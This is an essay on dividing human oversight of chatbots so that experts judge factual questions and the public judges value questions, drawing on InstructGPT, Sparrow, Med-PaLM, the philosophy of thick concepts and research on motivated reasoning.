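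He would ask people who can report the community's standards whether song lyrics are offensive. He would let the designers choose whether the chatbot sounds excited or neutral, since it is their product and nobody else has much of a claim to decide. He accepts that separate pipelines cost more and that somebody must still decide how much weight to give each one when they conflict. A later section covers that problem.

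Coyne uses the 2020 US presidential election as an example of a prompt that needs two pipelines, one to establish who won and one to decide whether a chatbot should say so. He gives the second decision to a representative group because refusing to answer raises a question of democratic legitimacy even when the fact is clear.

The group cannot change who won, but it can stop the chatbot from telling anyone. A user who sincerely wants to know may then conclude that the result is in doubt. How often people would draw that conclusion is a factual question, so there is a case for showing the group some research on it before the vote. Even then, the split ensures only that experts settle the facts, and the group could still vote to keep the chatbot from sharing them.

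### From one combined instruction to separate questions

OpenAI's InstructGPT project, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), used a single ranking. The project hired about 40 contractors to rank answers. For the final evaluation, it told them to look for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless, and usually to put truth and harmlessness first. But a rater could prefer a much more helpful answer if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the subject was not a high-stakes one such as medicine or law. This exception would not apply to the pregnant woman's question.

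That rule is a value judgement by OpenAI's researchers. Earlier in the same project, they made a different judgement by telling raters to put helpfulness first when producing the training data. A rater who followed both sets of instructions could have reversed her choice between the same two answers without changing her mind about any fact.

The contractors also answered yes-or-no questions about each response, such as whether it gave harmful advice, but the reward model learned only from the rankings. The researchers had earlier asked whether a response was "potentially harmful", but dropped that question because raters had to speculate too much about how customers would use the text. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the text was violent or denigrated a protected group.

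DeepMind split ratings further in the same year for a chatbot called Sparrow. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) wrote 23 rules, including "Do not offer financial advice", and had raters judge violations one rule at a time. Before choosing the best answer, raters also said whether each one was plausible and, if the chatbot had quoted a web page, whether the quotation supported the answer. The researchers trained one reward model on the choices and another on the rule judgements, then added the two scores when training the chatbot.

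One study tested whether narrow rules helped raters agree, using 1,078 conversations in which people tried to make a chatbot misbehave. Two raters judged each conversation against every specific rule and against one general rule that banned harmful statements. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement was 0.53 on whether the chatbot had broken any specific rule and 0.37 on whether it had broken the general one. The general rule was still useful, because people trying to make the chatbot break it found at least 19 conversations with harms that no specific rule covered.

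The better agreement has a drawback, which is that Sparrow's researchers answered many of the value questions in advance. They had already decided whether a chatbot ought to give financial advice, for example, so raters only had to check whether a response contained any, which is a nearly factual question.

*HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), from the chip company NVIDIA, kept an overall score but added others. About 200 raters in the United States scored answers from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The researchers wanted to know what made an answer helpful, partly because models trained on overall preferences can learn to treat longer answers as better.

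Correctness had a correlation of 0.85 with helpfulness, so it alone accounts for about 72.7 per cent of the variation in helpfulness scores (the square of the correlation). All four narrower scores together account for 73.0 per cent, so the other three add almost nothing. In the follow-up dataset, *HelpSteer2* (2024), the correlation rose to 0.94. Perhaps correct answers are also the helpful ones, at least for tasks such as summarising a document. Another possible reason is that the same person gave all five scores, and someone who likes an answer may mark it up on everything. Asking five questions therefore does not guarantee five separate judgements, and giving the questions to different people is one way to address this.

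### Med-PaLM and the question of harm

Google's evaluation of its medical model Med-PaLM came closest to the split, because clinicians and lay people answered different questions about the model's answers. In *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022), nine clinicians in Britain, the United States and India judged answers to 140 health questions of the kind people type into a search engine. They assessed the answers on twelve points, including whether an answer matched the scientific consensus, showed faulty reasoning or left out something important. Five lay people in India judged how helpful each answer was and how well it addressed what the person asking wanted to know.

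Lay raters found that 90.8 per cent of the answers from Flan-PaLM, the general model on which Med-PaLM was based, addressed the person's question, but clinicians found that only 61.9 per cent agreed with the scientific consensus. A developer who had asked only the lay raters whether Flan-PaLM was answering people's questions would have thought its answers were much better than they were. The numbers are rough, since only one clinician and one lay person rated each answer. The lay raters were also just five people in one country, so they had no authority to speak for the public.

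The clinicians also judged how likely an answer was to cause harm and how severe the harm could be. Likelihood is mostly a prediction, and clinicians seem the right people to make it. It is less clear that they should judge severity. The scale ran from no harm, through mild and moderate harm, to life-threatening injury and death. Nearly everyone ranks death as worse than a mild injury, but harms in the middle of the scale are harder to rank. A doctor can describe what a three-month relapse in the mother or a small but lasting effect on the child would be like, and how often people recover, but her training doesn't prepare her to decide which is worse.

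The researchers had also limited clinicians to physical and mental health, which left out moral and financial harm. The published version of *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* calls the harm ratings "subjective estimates", notes that physicians often differ over severity, and says that what counts as harm may vary between populations. A severity rating therefore mixes predictions with values, just as an overall verdict does. It would have been better for the clinicians to describe the possible outcomes and estimate their likelihood, and for a much larger lay group to rank the outcomes.

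Later medical work has mostly kept the arrangement. *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023), which evaluated Med-PaLM 2, again used separate physician and lay raters. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (2026), which compared models with Kenyan clinicians, included both extent and likelihood of harm among its 11 scores. In Rwanda, *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (2026) adapted the Med-PaLM 2 questions for six senior doctors, who earned about $9 for each answer they assessed. At that price, a developer has a good reason not to ask doctors questions that others could answer.

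### Do separate questions train better models?

There is some evidence that scoring separate aspects of an answer produces better training data than giving one overall score, though the effect is small. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, trained the same language model on two versions of a dataset with about 61,000 examples. One version used an overall score to decide which answer counted as better, and the other used the average of scores for separate aspects of each answer. Across 11 tests of skills such as reasoning, coding and truthfulness, the model averaged 56.8 before this training, 60.3 after training on overall scores and 61.0 after training on the averaged scores. Using separate aspects helped most with reasoning, truthfulness and following instructions, but results for coding, safety and factual knowledge were very slightly worse.

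All of the scores in that comparison came from GPT-4, so it isn't direct evidence about human raters. Ivison and colleagues also averaged the aspect scores with equal weight before training and didn't assign the questions to different groups, so any benefit came from asking separate questions. Their results for human ratings also suggest a benefit but are harder to interpret. The HelpSteer data did about as well as an older collection of overall preferences 17 times its size, but the two also differed in their prompts, answers and raters.

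Glaese and colleagues found a larger gain when they trained models to detect rule-breaking. They measured how often a detector gave a higher score to a conversation that broke a rule than to one that did not. A detector that considered one rule at a time did so 85 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for one that learned only whether a conversation was unsafe. The two detectors also used different training methods, which may explain some of the gap.

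These experiments support splitting the question into parts, but they provide little evidence about who should answer each part. To test that, a developer could train one model on doctors' predictions and the public's priorities, and another on overall verdicts from the same people. The developer would then have to decide which model was better. Most of the tests that Ivison and colleagues used have right answers, so they could show whether the first model knew more, but not whether it was better at balancing a mother's wishes against a child's safety.

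### The antidepressant question in eight parts

The table below divides the choice between the cautious and the supportive answer into eight questions.

| Question | Kind | Who might answer it | How to check the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Out of 100 women like her who stop now, how many will relapse within six months? | Factual | Psychiatrists | Studies, and what later happens to patients |
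| 2. Does this drug at this dose change the chance of a named problem in the child, and by how much? | Factual | Obstetricians and drug-safety researchers | Studies, and agreement between independent experts |
| 3. After reading each answer, how many women would see a doctor before stopping? | Factual | Women who have faced the choice, or researchers running a trial | What women actually do |
| 4. How much extra risk of relapse is worth accepting to avoid a 1 per cent chance of that problem? | Value | The public | Understanding, and stability over time |
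| 5. If her wish and her long-term health conflict, how far should a chatbot support her wish? | Value | The public | Understanding, and stability over time |
| 6. Should a chatbot give her the estimates, or only tell her to see a doctor? | Value | The public, after hearing how patients use such figures | Understanding, and stability over time |
| 7. How severe is the harm that this answer could cause? | Resists sorting | Both groups, after rewording | Depends on the rewording |
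| 8. Does the answer leave out anything that it should include? | Resists sorting | Both groups, after rewording | Depends on the rewording |

Question 3 is factual, but women who have faced the choice may judge it better than a psychiatrist, just as the wearer of Dewey's shoe knows best where it pinches. "Expert" therefore has to mean anyone in a position to know, with or without a medical degree. Question 6 is like the decision about the 2020 election because people can agree on all the figures and still disagree about whether a chatbot should give them.

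Questions 7 and 8 come almost directly from the clinicians' list for Med-PaLM. They are hard to classify as questions of fact or value because "severe" and "should" make a rater describe the answer and judge it at the same time. A developer can split question 8 into one question about what the answer omits and another about which of those omissions matter to a patient. A doctor can answer the first but can't settle the second alone. Rewording will not always work this well, as the next section explains.

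### Who does the sorting?

Someone else could have sorted the questions in that table differently. A doctor might say that question 6 is clinical, because frightened patients misread risks. A patients' group might say that it is about a woman's right to know. Both have a point, since how patients read the figures is a factual matter, but whether to withhold them for that reason is a question of values. If the person sorting the questions sides with the doctor, the public loses that decision even though nobody voted to take it away. The opposite mistake is to send "Is this drug safe?" to the public, who might then answer a question about biology on the basis of a popular rumour.

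In the designs described above, developers and professionals decided how to divide the questions. OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions for InstructGPT. Sparrow's researchers wrote its rules and consulted a company lawyer about the rules on legal, medical and financial advice. The Med-PaLM team held interviews and focus groups with clinicians to find out what else clinicians should rate. The team gave lay raters two questions, neither of them about harm.

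Coyne says that his framework covers disputes about how to weigh conflicting values, so designers, experts or a representative group might settle them. The same groups might decide how to sort the questions, but someone would still have to choose among the three. No way of sorting is neutral in the dispute over moral expertise. Someone who believes in moral experts has a reason to send question 5 to ethicists and treat their answers as evidence, while someone who does not has a reason to send it to the public and treat the public as an authority.

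A developer can reduce the sorter's power by publishing the list and letting either group object to it. Under the weak form of the split, the developer can also put a disputed question to both groups and compare their answers, which requires little more than a few extra ratings.

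## Words that describe and evaluate at once

Developers ask raters whether answers are harmful, helpful, biased, toxic or safe. Like "severe" in the Med-PaLM questions, each of these words both describes and evaluates an answer. A rater who calls the supportive answer to the pregnant woman harmful is predicting what it will do to her or the baby and saying that this would be bad. If nobody can separate the prediction from the judgement, a developer cannot send the prediction to doctors and the judgement to the public, and the split fails for some of the most common questions in AI oversight.

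### Thick concepts

In 1985 the philosopher Bernard Williams used the word "thick" for concepts that both describe and evaluate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* contrasts them with thin ones such as "good" and "wrong". Calling an act bad tells us little more than that the speaker disapproves of it, while calling it selfish also tells us that whoever did it put their own interests ahead of other people's. Williams said that thick concepts are guided by the world, because the facts help determine where they apply, and that they guide action, because they often give someone a reason to act. "Harmful" fits both descriptions. A rater who dislikes an answer cannot properly call it harmful if it affects nobody, and a developer who learns that an answer is harmful has a reason to stop the chatbot from giving it.

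In *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays* (2004), the American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that such words undermine any sharp opposition between facts and values. Mises Wire quotes his remark that nobody can state the descriptive meaning of "cruel" without using the word itself or a synonym. "Causes great suffering" doesn't capture that meaning, because chemotherapy causes great suffering and the doctors who give it are not cruel. But Putnam was attacking an inflated dichotomy, and a developer can agree with him and still want to separate facts from values in one particular questionnaire.

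### Could an outsider learn the word?

John McDowell, another philosopher, gave the best-known argument against pulling thick concepts apart. He was answering non-cognitivists, who hold that value judgements mainly express attitudes, such as approval, rather than beliefs. As Croom explains in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations*, they think that a person who calls an act courageous first notices some ordinary feature of it and then adds approval. McDowell's argument, from 1981, has three steps:

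1. If a thick word is a description with an attitude added, an outsider could learn the description alone and then apply the word to new cases just as the community does.
2. No outsider could do this without understanding why the community cares about the things it groups together.
3. So the word is not a description with an attitude added.

The usual example is "chaste". An outsider who doesn't understand the sexual morality behind the word might memorise a hundred acts that a community calls chaste and still not know whether the word applies to a new kind of act. She doesn't have to share the morality, but according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*, Williams thought an anthropologist must at least grasp the point of the word in imagination.

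Croom tests a description of courage as strength and determination in the face of conflict. A man who slaps crying babies in a hospital so that he can read in peace shows both, and nobody would call him courageous. Adding "and not foolish" to the description would exclude some bad examples, but only by reintroducing an evaluation.

The word "harmful" causes the same problem. Suppose an outsider learns that raters use it for answers that leave people in pain or distress. She will then mark an answer as harmful if it tells a woman the truth about a serious diagnosis, or persuades a man with an abscess to see a dentist. To see her mistake, she has to understand what the raters are trying to protect.

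The second step of the argument is supported mostly by its plausibility and by philosophers' poor record of finding descriptions that work. A reward model can score new answers for harm, but this does not show that an outsider could apply the word "harm" from a description alone. The raters the model learned from understood the point of the word, and the model had also learned from human writing about harm.

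### Pulling description and evaluation apart

R. M. Hare, whom McDowell criticises, thought that any thick word could be given a neutral equivalent, even where the language has none. For example, we could say "rude" in a tone of voice that leaves out the disapproval. Simon Blackburn adds that people need to separate description from evaluation to criticise each other's words. In his example, men who call adult women cute are responding to a childlike, unthreatening appearance with admiration or desire. A critic wants to distinguish the appearance from the admiration, and Blackburn thinks she could not do so if the two were inseparable. His opponents can answer that "cute" still implies something general about a childlike appearance, so the critic can object that no such appearance deserves admiration in an adult.

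Other philosophers separate the description from the evaluation without claiming that the description alone determines where the word applies. Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka propose that an act is courageous if somebody accepts harm or risk for the sake of goods greater than that harm, and the act is good for that reason. A man who risks his life to win a small bet is not courageous under this definition, because the bet is not worth a life. Each part of the definition is clear, but nobody can apply it without judging which goods are worth which risks. The definition escapes McDowell's argument because it too implies that an outsider who knows only the description will misapply the word.

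In the same way, "this answer is harmful" would mean roughly that the answer is bad because of certain effects on people's lives, but the word would not specify which effects. This leads to three views of what happens when a developer asks a psychiatrist whether the supportive answer is harmful.

| View of "harmful" | What the psychiatrist can do | What the public has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral description plus disapproval (Hare) | Apply the description to any answer, including new kinds | The disapproval |
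| Bad because of effects that the word does not specify (after Elstein and Hurka) | Predict the effects | A judgement of which effects make an answer bad, repeated when new kinds of effect turn up |
| A single concept that nobody can divide (McDowell, Williams) | Answer only if she also understands what people want to protect | Nothing separate, because whoever answers gives an overall verdict |

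Dividing oversight between experts and the public works easily on Hare's view, but McDowell's argument is strongest against that view. On the middle view, the division works only if experts and the public keep talking to each other.

Labels cause another problem for raters who reject the values behind them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who object to the idea of chastity are reluctant to say either "Isolde is chaste" or "Isolde isn't chaste", because both seem to endorse the standard. A rater who must answer yes or no to "Is this text indecent?" may be in the same position. If she answers no, the developer will record that the text passed a standard she thinks nobody should use.

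A psychiatrist can still estimate how many women will relapse. McDowell's argument is about words like "harmful", and it would damage the split more widely only if the terms experts use to state facts also carried value judgments.

### Mixed claims

The philosopher Anna Alexandrova thinks this has happened in much of social science and medicine. Her paper *Can the science of well-being be objective?* defines a mixed claim as an empirical claim about a cause or correlation in which the definition of at least one term presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic value judgement. One of her examples is the finding that long commutes are correlated with lower well-being. Researchers can test this with surveys and measurements of stress hormones, but first they have to decide what well-being is. Some psychologists define it as having more pleasant than unpleasant feelings, others as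 satisfaction with one's life as a whole, and others as good functioning, which includes competence and a sense of meaning.

The choice can change the result. In 2010 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that a high income improves people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being. So whether money makes people better off depends partly on which of the two matters. "Relapse" is probably a milder case, but someone still had to decide how many symptoms are bad enough to count and how long they must last.

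Values enter science in other ways too. They give people reasons to do research, influence which topics get studied, rule out cruel experiments and sometimes determine which theory scientists choose when several fit the evidence equally well. They can affect how much evidence a scientist demands, or tempt her to cheat. Alexandrova argues that even without all these influences, the finding about commuting would still depend on a view of what makes a life go well.

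In 1961 the philosopher Ernest Nagel proposed a remedy close to the split between experts on facts and the public on values. In his view, scientists should report only conditional claims, such as "If well-being means good functioning over a lifetime, then happiness can impede it". Philosophers or voters could then decide whether the definition was right, so scientists would not have to.

Alexandrova's *Value-Added Science* rejects this division of labour, partly because value choices keep coming up after research has started. A researcher measuring life satisfaction must decide what counts as a sincere and serious answer, and Alexandrova finds the idea of scientists consulting an authority on values each time comical. She also thinks scientists learn about values from facts. Child psychologists believe that attachment is crucial to a child's well-being because they have seen what orphanages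 do to children. Sociologists who studied people long after a divorce came to see it as a chance for growth as well as a loss. A public that defined harm to children without hearing from such researchers would probably define it worse.

She doesn't want scientists to choose alone either. They may impose a definition that the people they study have good reason to reject, or not notice that they have chosen one. She heard of a British Treasury economist who insisted, "Cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means!"

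Alexandrova therefore proposes three rules. Researchers should state the values built into their definitions. They should check whether a finding holds on every serious definition. If it does, as the finding that unemployment is damaging seems to, the dispute about values doesn't matter. If it doesn't, they should put the definition to a public deliberation that includes scholars, the researchers, officials who will use the results and a representative sample of the people affected.

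Her model is a consultation that Britain's Office for National Statistics held between 2010 and 2012 on how to measure national well-being. The office published possible measures and asked whether anything was missing and whether the balance between subjective and objective measures was right. The final measure includes happiness, satisfaction and a sense of meaning as well as life expectancy and education. The office largely settled the experts' dispute by including as many items as it practically could, but a chatbot that has to choose between a cautious and a supportive answer cannot include both. The office also relied on people who chose to respond, and they may differ from the wider population.

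### Two criticisms of Alexandrova

In *Evaluating Alexandrova on Nagel*, a 2023 article in a student philosophy journal, Holroyd argues that Alexandrova confuses whether conditional claims make science free of values with whether scientists should use them. He agrees with her that they do not make science free of values, because somebody still has to choose the definition, but he thinks scientists should use them anyway. For example, if a researcher lets people name their own class and finds that class is strongly correlated with saving, another economist who defines class by occupation may misuse the result. Starting the claim with "If class means self-identification, then…" prevents that and prompts someone to test the other definition. Scientists can still explain in the same article why they prefer one definition, so their knowledge about values is not wasted.

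Holroyd also responds to another philosopher, Ludwig, who objects that the rewriting never ends. To study whether religious people have more friends, a researcher must define "religious" and "friend", and those definitions will contain further contested words. Holroyd replies that a researcher can stop once the main terms are clear enough. That seems right for most purposes, though people may disagree about when the terms are clear enough.

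The other criticism gives more support to separating facts from values. Lewens (2025), in *Towards a Direct Role for Values in the Heart of Science*, points out that values can influence how a term is defined without being part of the definition. Public Health England at first counted any death after a positive Covid test as a Covid death, partly to avoid underestimating the toll. It later limited its daily figures to deaths within 28 days of a test. Both decisions required judging which errors would be worse, but once officials had settled on 28 days, a clerk could count the deaths without making any such judgement. Lewens says the same of obesity, which doctors define as a body mass index above 30. The cut-off marks people whose risk is high enough to justify treatment, but calculating the index requires only height and weight.

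So a claim that is mixed in Alexandrova's sense need not be thick in McDowell's sense. An outsider with no interest in public health could apply the 28-day rule perfectly. The drawback is that the rule counts as a Covid death someone who recovered from Covid and died in a car crash three weeks after the test.

### Mazur: separate only the blatant values

The sociologist Allan Mazur, writing with Marino and Becker in *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values*, gives a more practical reply, which he first published in 1979. He thinks the philosophical argument sets the wrong standard by suggesting that the separation must be total. A practical decision only requires separating blatant value statements from statements of fact. Values that all sides share, or that are too subtle to affect the decision, can remain in the factual statements. In his example of a nuclear power plant,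 "How many cancers per year will it cause?" is a factual question and "How many should we accept for this much electricity?" is a question of values. The word "cancer" may carry some disapproval, but all sides in the dispute share it.

Mazur tested the idea on a bitter dispute over high-voltage power lines in New York State. He acted as a referee by post and asked experts on both sides to list the facts in dispute. Andrew Marino and Robert Becker, who opposed the lines, sent three claims: that the electric and magnetic fields can cause biological effects in people, that they are likely to, and that nobody can show that the likely effects are "nonhazardous". Experts who had defended the lines complained that the claims were too vague to test. The claims were also almost impossible to refute, because proving that something has no effect means ruling out every possible effect.

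Marino and Becker then rewrote their list. They now claimed that people exposed to the field of a specified line for as little as five years would be more likely to differ from unexposed people in growth, stress, heart and nervous system function, and behaviour. They gave measures for each, such as height, blood pressure and reaction time. Two of the four experts on the other side found this specific enough to disagree with. A third still thought it almost impossible to judge and suggested improvements, and the fourth did not comment. One expert also cleared up a misunderstanding by denying ever having said that such effects were impossible.

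This is one small trial, and Mazur himself judged it largely successful. The experts who defended the lines refused to go on to a debate, some because it might give their critics credibility. Still, hostile experts agreed on much of what a test would look like, partly because "nonhazardous" was no longer on the list. Comparing blood pressures could show whether the lines affect people, and somebody else would then have to decide whether the effect was bad enough to matter.

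Mazur's standard also depends on who is in the dispute. Doctors, developers and American patients may not notice a value they all share, even if it is obvious to users elsewhere. Stamenkovic (2024) defends a similar standard for science in *Straightening the 'value-laden turn'*, arguing that researchers should minimise, rather than try to exclude, the influence of outside values when they accept or reject claims.

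### Rewriting "this answer is harmful"

A developer could apply Mazur's method to the antidepressant case by replacing "Is this answer harmful?" with a definition and a prediction. Suppose a representative group of citizens approves this definition: one answer is harmful compared with another if it leads to at least two more psychiatric hospital admissions within six months for every 100 women like this one who read it. The developer then asks psychiatrists how many of the 100 would enter hospital after reading each answer. If they estimate four for the supportive answer and one for the cautious one, the supportive answer is harmful. If they estimate two and one, it is not. (The numbers are invented.)

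The psychiatrists no longer have to decide how bad a result must be to count as harm, and researchers can compare their estimates with what happens to patients. Anyone who dislikes the verdict can see whether to challenge the estimate or the definition. If the citizens later change the threshold from two to three, the psychiatrists don't have to start again. The wording also avoids a problem that Mazur describes. No amount of evidence could justify a firm no to "Could this answer harm someone?", just as none could rule out the claim that apple juice has harmful effects.

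A definition also makes labels safer to reuse. *Demarcating value demarcation in ML* warns that a system which suits one purpose may not suit another. For example, demographic parity, a statistical definition of fairness that requires equal outcomes across groups, may be undesirable in medical diagnosis because some diseases affect some groups more than others. A developer who inherits thousands of answers marked "biased" therefore needs to know which definition the raters used. The paper recommends thorough documentation, and the conditional wording that Holroyd defends would put the definition in the label itself.

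But the definition goes wrong in new cases. Suppose a chatbot's answer persuades severely depressed women to accept hospital treatment that they need. Admissions rise, so the answer counts as harmful. Another answer convinces women that their families will never understand them, and they stop talking to anyone but the chatbot. Nobody enters hospital, so this answer doesn't count as harmful. A psychiatrist who only follows the wording would make both mistakes, although anyone who understood why the citizens cared about admissions would notice them. McDowell's argument about moral communities applies to the questionnaire in the same way.

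Other rating words have similar gaps:

| Word | A possible public definition | Question for people who can find out | A case it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 people who follow the advice need emergency treatment | How many would need it? | Advice that slowly damages people's health over ten years |
| Helpful | The user completes the task she described | How many users complete it? | A user who succeeds at something she will regret |
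| Toxic | The text contains a word from an agreed list of slurs | Does it contain one? | A man quoting the abuse that someone shouted at him |
| Biased | The system misdiagnoses one group at least 2 percentage points more often than another | What are the error rates? | A system that is equally bad for everyone |

Developers can fix a definition once they know it has a gap. In the hospital case, they could ask about severe episodes of depression instead of admissions. But the citizens might not know that admissions are a poor measure of illness unless a psychiatrist told them, which supports Alexandrova's view that experts should help with definitions. Lewens gives an example from biology, where Frankham and colleagues compared definitions of "species" partly by asking which would do most to protect biodiversity. To do this, they needed to know a lot about both genetics and the aims of conservation.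 If psychiatrists help draft a definition of harm, the public can still have the final vote, but its choice will depend on the options the experts thought to offer.

A developer could also let raters of any background mark cases where the definition seems to fail its purpose, and send those cases back to the citizens. Sparrow's general rule against harm was similarly useful because it covered cases that the specific rules missed. A rater who marks a case is using "harmful" to describe and evaluate at once, but only to ask the citizens for a decision.

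Until the citizens reply, someone has to decide what the chatbot tells the next woman who asks. Under the weak form of the split, a developer can let the psychiatrists decide temporarily. Under the strong form, neither group has the authority to decide, because the psychiatrists may not judge what counts as harm and the public has not yet been asked. How much this matters depends on how often new cases come up. They are probably rare in questions about the dose of a single drug and very common in open conversation about somebody's life.

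## Whether raters keep facts and values apart

Defining "harmful" carefully helps only if raters answer the question they are asked. Suppose a developer asks a psychiatrist how many of 100 women will relapse after reading the supportive answer. If she feels strongly that patients should make their own decisions, she may give a low number without noticing that this view affected her estimate. A rater with no medical training might do the same, or trust whichever answer sounds more confident.

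Most of the evidence on such errors comes from political surveys and experiments that have little to do with chatbots. Fewer studies examine how people, and the reward models trained on their choices, rate AI answers.

### Telling factual statements from opinions

Pew Research Center's *Distinguishing Between Factual and Opinion Statements in the News* asked 5,035 US adults in February and March 2018 whether each of a series of statements was factual or an opinion. A statement counted as factual if evidence could prove or disprove it, even if it was false. Five statements were factual, such as "President Barack Obama was born in the United States", and five were opinions, such as "Government is almost always wasteful and inefficient".

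Most people classified at least three of the five statements in each set correctly, but somebody guessing at random would do that half the time. People were also more likely to call a statement factual if it suited their party. Among Democrats, 89 per cent recognised the statement about Obama's birthplace as factual, compared with 63 per cent of Republicans. Pew counted the statement that a $15 minimum wage is essential for the health of the US economy as an opinion, but 37 per cent of Democrats and 17 per cent of Republicans called it factual. Some of them may have had good reason, since economists can study the effects of a minimum wage, and the statement closely resembles one of Alexandrova's mixed claims.

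Pew also included two statements it considered borderline. One was a prediction that extra scrutiny of Muslim Americans would not reduce terrorism, and most people called it an opinion. This is a problem for dividing oversight between experts and the public, because much of the experts' job would be to make predictions. If a member of the public hears a psychiatrist predict that 30 in 100 women will relapse, and takes this as just an opinion, they may feel free to ignore it when deciding how much risk is acceptable.

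In *Fact-opinion differentiation* (2024), Mettler and Mondak reported a March 2019 survey of 2,500 Americans that reused Pew's ten clear statements and added two. On average, respondents classified 59.9 per cent of the statements correctly, and 45.7 per cent of respondents did no better than chance. Only 26 per cent recognised "The Earth is between 5,000 and 10,000 years old" as a factual claim, though a false one. Mettler and Mondak suspect that many of the others thought people who say this are wrong but entitled to their opinion.

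They also separated partisan mistakes from other mistakes. Each person's accuracy score was the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by 12, with negative scores set to zero. A similar score measured how far the answers favoured the person's own party. Accuracy averaged 26.9 per cent and partisan error 28.5 per cent, and the remaining 44.6 per cent was error with no partisan pattern. Pure guessing would produce about 11 per cent on each of the first two scores, so the averages overstate both accuracy and partisan error, though both exceed chance. Better-educated and better-informed people made fewer non-partisan errors but hardly fewer partisan ones.

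Some of this partisanship is insincere. In *Less Partisan but No More Competent*, Graham and Yair describe four experiments with 10,614 people in the United States and Israel in 2021 and 2022. They suspected that people were using the question "fact or opinion?" to express what they thought of a statement, so they let some participants say whether they agreed with it or thought it accurate before classifying it. The gap between political camps narrowed in all four experiments, although in one the change could have been due to chance. Graham and Yair estimate that insincere answers inflate the gap by 50 to 60 per cent in the United States and about 30 per cent in Israel.

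However, accuracy did not improve. Some people had known the right answer but withheld it to make a point. Others had given the right answer only because it suited their side, and got it wrong once they answered sincerely. The difficulty extends beyond these two countries. A survey in ten European countries, *That's just, like, your opinion*, found that people had considerable trouble classifying six statements about the European Union.

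Raters in a divided system would not normally have to separate questions of fact from questions of value, because the developer does that beforehand. But whoever sorts the questions also has political views, and Mettler and Mondak's results suggest that hiring educated people to do it would make the sorting less random, though not much less partisan.

### Moral views and beliefs about consequences

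A rater may know that a question is factual and still let her values influence the answer. Liu and Ditto studied this with moral disputes in *What Dilemma?* (2013). A later chapter, Liu, Wojcik and Ditto's *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*, describes the main studies. In one, over 1,500 people answered questions about the death penalty, embryonic stem cell research, "enhanced" interrogation and teaching high school students about condoms. They first said how wrong each practice was regardless of its results, for example whether the death penalty is wrong even if it prevents violent crime. They then estimated its drawbacks and benefits.

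On all four issues, the more people thought a practice was wrong in itself, the more harm and the less good they expected from it. Few people thought a practice was wrong but effective. The pattern also appeared in the philosophers' example of pushing a large man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley. People who found this immoral thought the man was less likely to stop the trolley and would suffer more.

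These correlations could arise simply because people disapprove of things they believe to be harmful, which would be reasonable. Liu and Ditto therefore ran an experiment in which participants gave their views on the death penalty before and after reading an essay that attacked or defended it on purely moral grounds. Neither essay mentioned deterrence or wrongful convictions, so neither could justify a change in beliefs about them. Yet people who read the attack became more inclined to believe that innocent people are executed and that the penalty does not prevent crime, while those who read the defence shifted in the opposite direction. Participants gave their second answers soon after reading the essay, so the experiment does not show whether the new beliefs lasted.

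Barron, Becker and Huck (2025), in *Motivated political reasoning*, used a weaker intervention, bringing people's values to mind without trying to change them. In January 2020, 385 Americans said how far they agreed with six moral statements, such as "People should be allowed to migrate freely between countries". They then said how likely they thought six related factual statements were to be true, such as that all countries benefit economically from the free movement of labour. Another 375 people saw only the factual statements.

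The researchers scored beliefs from 1 to 5, with higher scores for beliefs that support left-wing positions. Among people who saw only the factual statements, those on the left averaged 0.27 points higher than those on the right. The gap was 0.47 points among people who had stated their values first. The overall distribution of beliefs barely changed, because people on the left and right shifted in opposite directions.

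This result calls for some caution. Barron and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance, including the one about a wider gap between left and right, but not the regression that supports it. Two related hypotheses failed. They also chose statements on which there is no clear scientific consensus, and people may be less free to believe what suits them when the evidence is clear. Still, the experiment closely resembles a form on which a developer asks both a value question and a factual question.

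Graham and Yair reduced partisanship by asking for people's views first, which seems to conflict with this lesson, but the two experiments asked for different views. Graham and Yair's participants gave their view on the very statement they were about to classify, so they were no longer tempted to express it through the classification. In the other experiment, participants gave their view on a moral question next to the factual one, which reminded them what they would like the facts to be. For the antidepressant case, I would ask raters to estimate relapse before asking anything about a woman's right to decide, and let them say in a separate box which answer they liked.

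Telling raters to be objective may not be enough to keep their values out of their judgments of fact. *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief* reports three studies in which people treated moral considerations as legitimate grounds for believing something that the evidence did not support. An example is whether to believe that a friend is innocent of a crime. Somebody who thinks loyalty is a good reason to believe in her friend understands the instruction to be objective but disagrees with it.

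### Are experts less prone to this?

General knowledge does not seem to keep people from mixing facts and values. According to Pacific Standard's *Red 'Facts,' Blue 'Facts'*, Liu and Ditto found a stronger link between moral views and factual beliefs among people who had strong moral convictions and considered themselves well informed, though such people are not necessarily experts.

In a better test in 2016, the law professor Dan Kahan and colleagues gave problems of statutory interpretation to 253 sitting judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. They wrote the problems so that people's cultural values might sway how they read the law. The public's answers followed their values, and the students' did too, a little less strongly, but the judges' and lawyers' did not. Yet on contested issues outside the law, such as climate change and legalising marijuana, the judges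 were divided along the same cultural lines as everybody else.

So training may protect people's judgement from their politics only within their profession. If this holds for medicine, a psychiatrist's politics should have fairly little effect on her estimate of relapse, but they may affect her view on whether chatbots make teenagers lonely as much as anyone's would. The inference is loose, because interpreting a statute differs from predicting what will happen to a patient. But it suggests choosing experts for each question rather than using one panel of clever people for all of them.

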